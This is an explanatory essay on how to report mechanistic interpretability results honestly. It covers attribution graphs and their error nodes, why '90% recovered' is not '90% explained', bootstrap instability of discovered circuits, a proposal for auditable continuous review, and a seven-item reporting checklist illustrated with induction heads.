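A researcher who can't rule out a rival explanation, or who can explain only part of a behaviour, may still have a result worth publishing, but it is hard to word the result so that readers don't take it for the whole account. Some of the most explicit statements of what an explanation leaves out come from Anthropic, whose researchers mark the unexplained parts of a computation on their diagrams of it.

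### Error nodes and completeness scores

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents attribution graphs, each of which traces how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team first trains a transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. The transcoder has many more units than the blocks it replaces. These units are called features. Few are active at a time, and many stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. The replacement model is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

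To study a single prompt, the team adds error nodes that correct the transcoder's mistakes, and copies the original model's attention patterns. These corrections force the output to match the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the steps are right. The corrections also apply only to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. In the graph, an error node affects later features but has no inputs, so readers can see where the explanation stops.

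Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature, which gets 90% from an earlier feature, which gets 90% from the prompt. Error nodes supply the other 10% each time. Completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, because the error nodes' share compounds over the three steps.

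For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, whose 10 million features can write to all later layers. With transcoders trained on one layer at a time, the same prompt had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. In another example, the single-layer graph also had longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 2.3. But shorter paths aren't always more accurate. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the cross-layer graph collapsed a long chain of features and hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the graph with the better score describes the model less accurately.

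Neither score measures how much of the mechanism anyone understands. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all of a model's own neurons as the features gives a replacement score of 1, although this simplifies nothing. The graphs become less complete as researchers make them readable. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting.

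The scores also ignore attention patterns, which the graph takes as given even when they are what needs explaining. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended there, which is the key step in an induction head.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, one at each position. On the Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead. So these heads didn't rely only on a record of the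 exact preceding word.

### How often does the method work?

A set of successful case studies can suggest that a method usually works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by reporting that its graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This figure is a rough personal judgement, but much better than no figure. The paper describes its published cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others.

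Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can reach an answer by more than one route. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became Sacramento. But they report that this two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut, a direct path in the graph from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt they studied had several such parallel paths.

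Researchers from five organisations later replicated the method in a joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. They describe a graph as an "execution trace", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They found that a better match to the original model's outputs didn't guarantee a better graph. Further training brought one replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

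*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) limits its graphs to the difference between two versions of a model and treats the computation the versions share as background. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the interpretability team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Readers can judge from this description how much confidence to place in the results, which they can't judge from a score.

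### Why 90% recovered is not 90% explained

Papers that report a circuit's faithfulness often give a single percentage, and readers can easily mistake "recovers 90% of performance" for "explains 90% of the mechanism". Suppose that circuits A and B share no parts, and that each sends a signal of 0.9 to a later component. That component stays on throughout and passes on the sum of the signals it receives, up to a maximum of 1. The model's logit difference is four times that component's output.

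| What is running | Total signal | Logit difference | Share of the intact model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both circuits | 1.8, capped at 1 | 4.0 | 100% |
| A alone | 0.9 | 3.6 | 90% |
| B alone | 0.9 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each of these percentages measures only how well the model does with the other circuit off. They can't be shares of the mechanism, because A and B would then together explain 180% of it. A team that had found only A might attribute the missing 10% to a few minor components, even though B does as much as A.

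Removing A from the intact model lowers the logit difference by only 10%, because B still supplies 90% of it. So A contributes 90% if we switch it on first and 10% if we switch it on second. Averaging over both orders gives each circuit its Shapley value, which is 50%. These shares add up to 100%, but they hide the duplication, because two circuits that each supplied half of the signal and couldn't replace each other would also get 50% each. It is more informative to report both that A alone recovers 90% of the logit difference and that removing A lowers it by 10%.

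### Which error bars does a circuit need?

The 90% also depends on how researchers measure it. In Miller and colleagues' 2024 tests, changing the ablation method was enough to push the Mary and John circuit's score above 100%. The metric can matter just as much. Suppose a model chooses between "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear", with logits of 1, 1 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is 21%. If patching a head lowers the logit for "unclear" to 0, that probability doubles to 42%, so the head seems important. But the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent" is still 0, so the head seems irrelevant on that metric.

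Another source of uncertainty is the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. For a connection e, a prompt x and an altered prompt x′, the importance score is

S(e, x, x′) = (metric with e patched from x′) − (metric in the clean run).

Researchers want the average of S over every prompt that the behaviour covers, but can only average over a sample. They then keep the connections whose averages pass a cut-off.

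In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its average. When the scores were estimated from gradients, a common shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Even the smaller variation can change which connections a circuit includes. If a connection has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error over 100 prompts is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.98, the connection would appear in the circuit for only about two in three samples of 100 prompts.

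Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then reran the whole search. They did this 100 times. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between the resulting circuits was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts.

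Some of these circuits were poor explanations. In one Llama model, the Mary and John circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability tells us little about good circuits. The results for a task that requires choosing a later year are more worrying, because circuits with similar faithfulness scores had very different connections. Six of the seven search settings gave a circuit error of 19 or 20%, yet one of those circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one.

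Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89 to reach that. Researchers should also list how often each connection was selected, because the average overlap alone can't distinguish a circuit with a stable core from one that changes throughout.

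However, stable circuits are not necessarily accurate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a search method whose circuits are more consistent than those of an older method, but not always more faithful. It also points out that a method could get a perfect stability score by returning the same circuit for every task.

The bootstrap gives an error bar for the sample of prompts only. Researchers choose the ablation method and the metric deliberately, and collecting more prompts won't make the differences between those choices go away. The results for each reasonable choice therefore belong in a separate list. (Mahale's filing rule, which requires most defensible analyses to agree, starts from a list like this.)

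For small networks, a proof can sometimes replace sampling. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the full model on every input in a neighbourhood. The size of that neighbourhood is an essential part of the claim, because the circuits are trivial if it is too small and it includes unrealistic inputs if it is too large.

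### Updating claims after publication

Error bars can't warn readers about evidence that appears later. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a system of continuous reviewing to supplement peer review. They cite the dispute over permutation networks as evidence that the field needs one. Their proposal has three parts:

- **A shared platform** for replications, criticisms and failed experiments that are too small for a paper. One of their examples is a comment under a blog post, in which a researcher retested the Mary and John circuit with another method and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference.
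- **Guidelines** that the community develops from these discussions and keeps revising, such as comparing every result with a randomised model.
- **A record of dependencies**, which links each claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these fails, the system flags the claim and alerts the people following it.

In the permutation dispute, the case for cosets relied partly on experiments that later gave the same results in networks that couldn't use cosets. With a record of which conclusions depended on which experiments, readers could have seen at once which conclusions to reconsider.

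Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, and that verifying claims about the largest models may be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that public portfolios of reviews and replications would give people a reason to take part. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because the platform is still a proposal.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to be minimal and only one consideration among many. In their invented example, a model flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. Auditors approve the prompts, the altered prompts and the baselines, and they reproduce the main results on new prompts. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they use the logit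 difference instead, several of the components have no effect or a negative one.

The central claim fails even though the study passed nearly every check. The replication didn't reveal the error because it used the same metric. Counting the checks a study passes is therefore a poor way to judge it.

The record of dependencies seems the most promising part, because authors could start now by adding a table to each paper. It is also harder to fill in without thinking than a checklist, since authors have to decide which result supports which claim. The proposal to calculate a claim's probability from those of its supporting claims seems less useful. Lan and colleagues intend these scores only as suggestions for people to check, but a figure such as 0.83 would look more precise than the guesses behind it.

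### What should a report include?

Lan and colleagues leave the specific rules to the community. The problems described above suggest seven items for any claim about a mechanism:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | The output that the claim is about, what the score compares, and the method of averaging |
| Range of inputs and models | The prompts and models tested, and how many attempts gave no useful result |
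| Level of description | Whether the claim concerns heads, neurons, features or an algorithm, and what it takes as given |
| Share accounted for | Performance with the circuit alone and the loss from removing it, with error bars and the results for other ablation methods |
| Rivals tested | Each rival, an experiment for which it predicts a different result, and what happened |
| Relation to earlier explanations | Whether the new account refutes, absorbs, restricts or complements each one, makes it redundant, describes the same mechanism, or leaves the matter undecided |
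| What would reverse the claim | A specific result that would lead the authors to withdraw it |

Authors must be allowed to enter "undecided", or they will be tempted to claim more than their experiments show. The answer to the last item must name an experiment to run, not just say that more research is needed.

### Rewriting a claim about induction heads

"Induction heads are the mechanism behind in-context learning" fails on nearly every item. It names no models or metric, and "the mechanism" excludes every rival. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion experiments support a more careful version:

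In conventionally trained language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, we removed the attention heads with the highest induction scores but spared the strongest function vector heads. Accuracy, averaged over 19 tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt, fell about as much as when we removed random heads. We also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did. We therefore restrict the induction-head explanation to the second metric for models of this size. We can't say what share of accuracy depends on induction, because some heads have both high induction scores and high function vector scores. We would withdraw the restriction if, under another ablation method, removing induction heads reduced accuracy clearly more than removing random heads. We don't call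 induction heads redundant, because we haven't tested whether they matter for accuracy once the function vector heads are disabled.

An abstract can leave out the procedure, but it should keep the models, the two metrics and the open question: "In large, conventionally trained language models, induction heads help predictions improve over the course of a text but seem to add little of their own to accuracy on few-shot tasks; whether they could serve as a backup on those tasks is untested."
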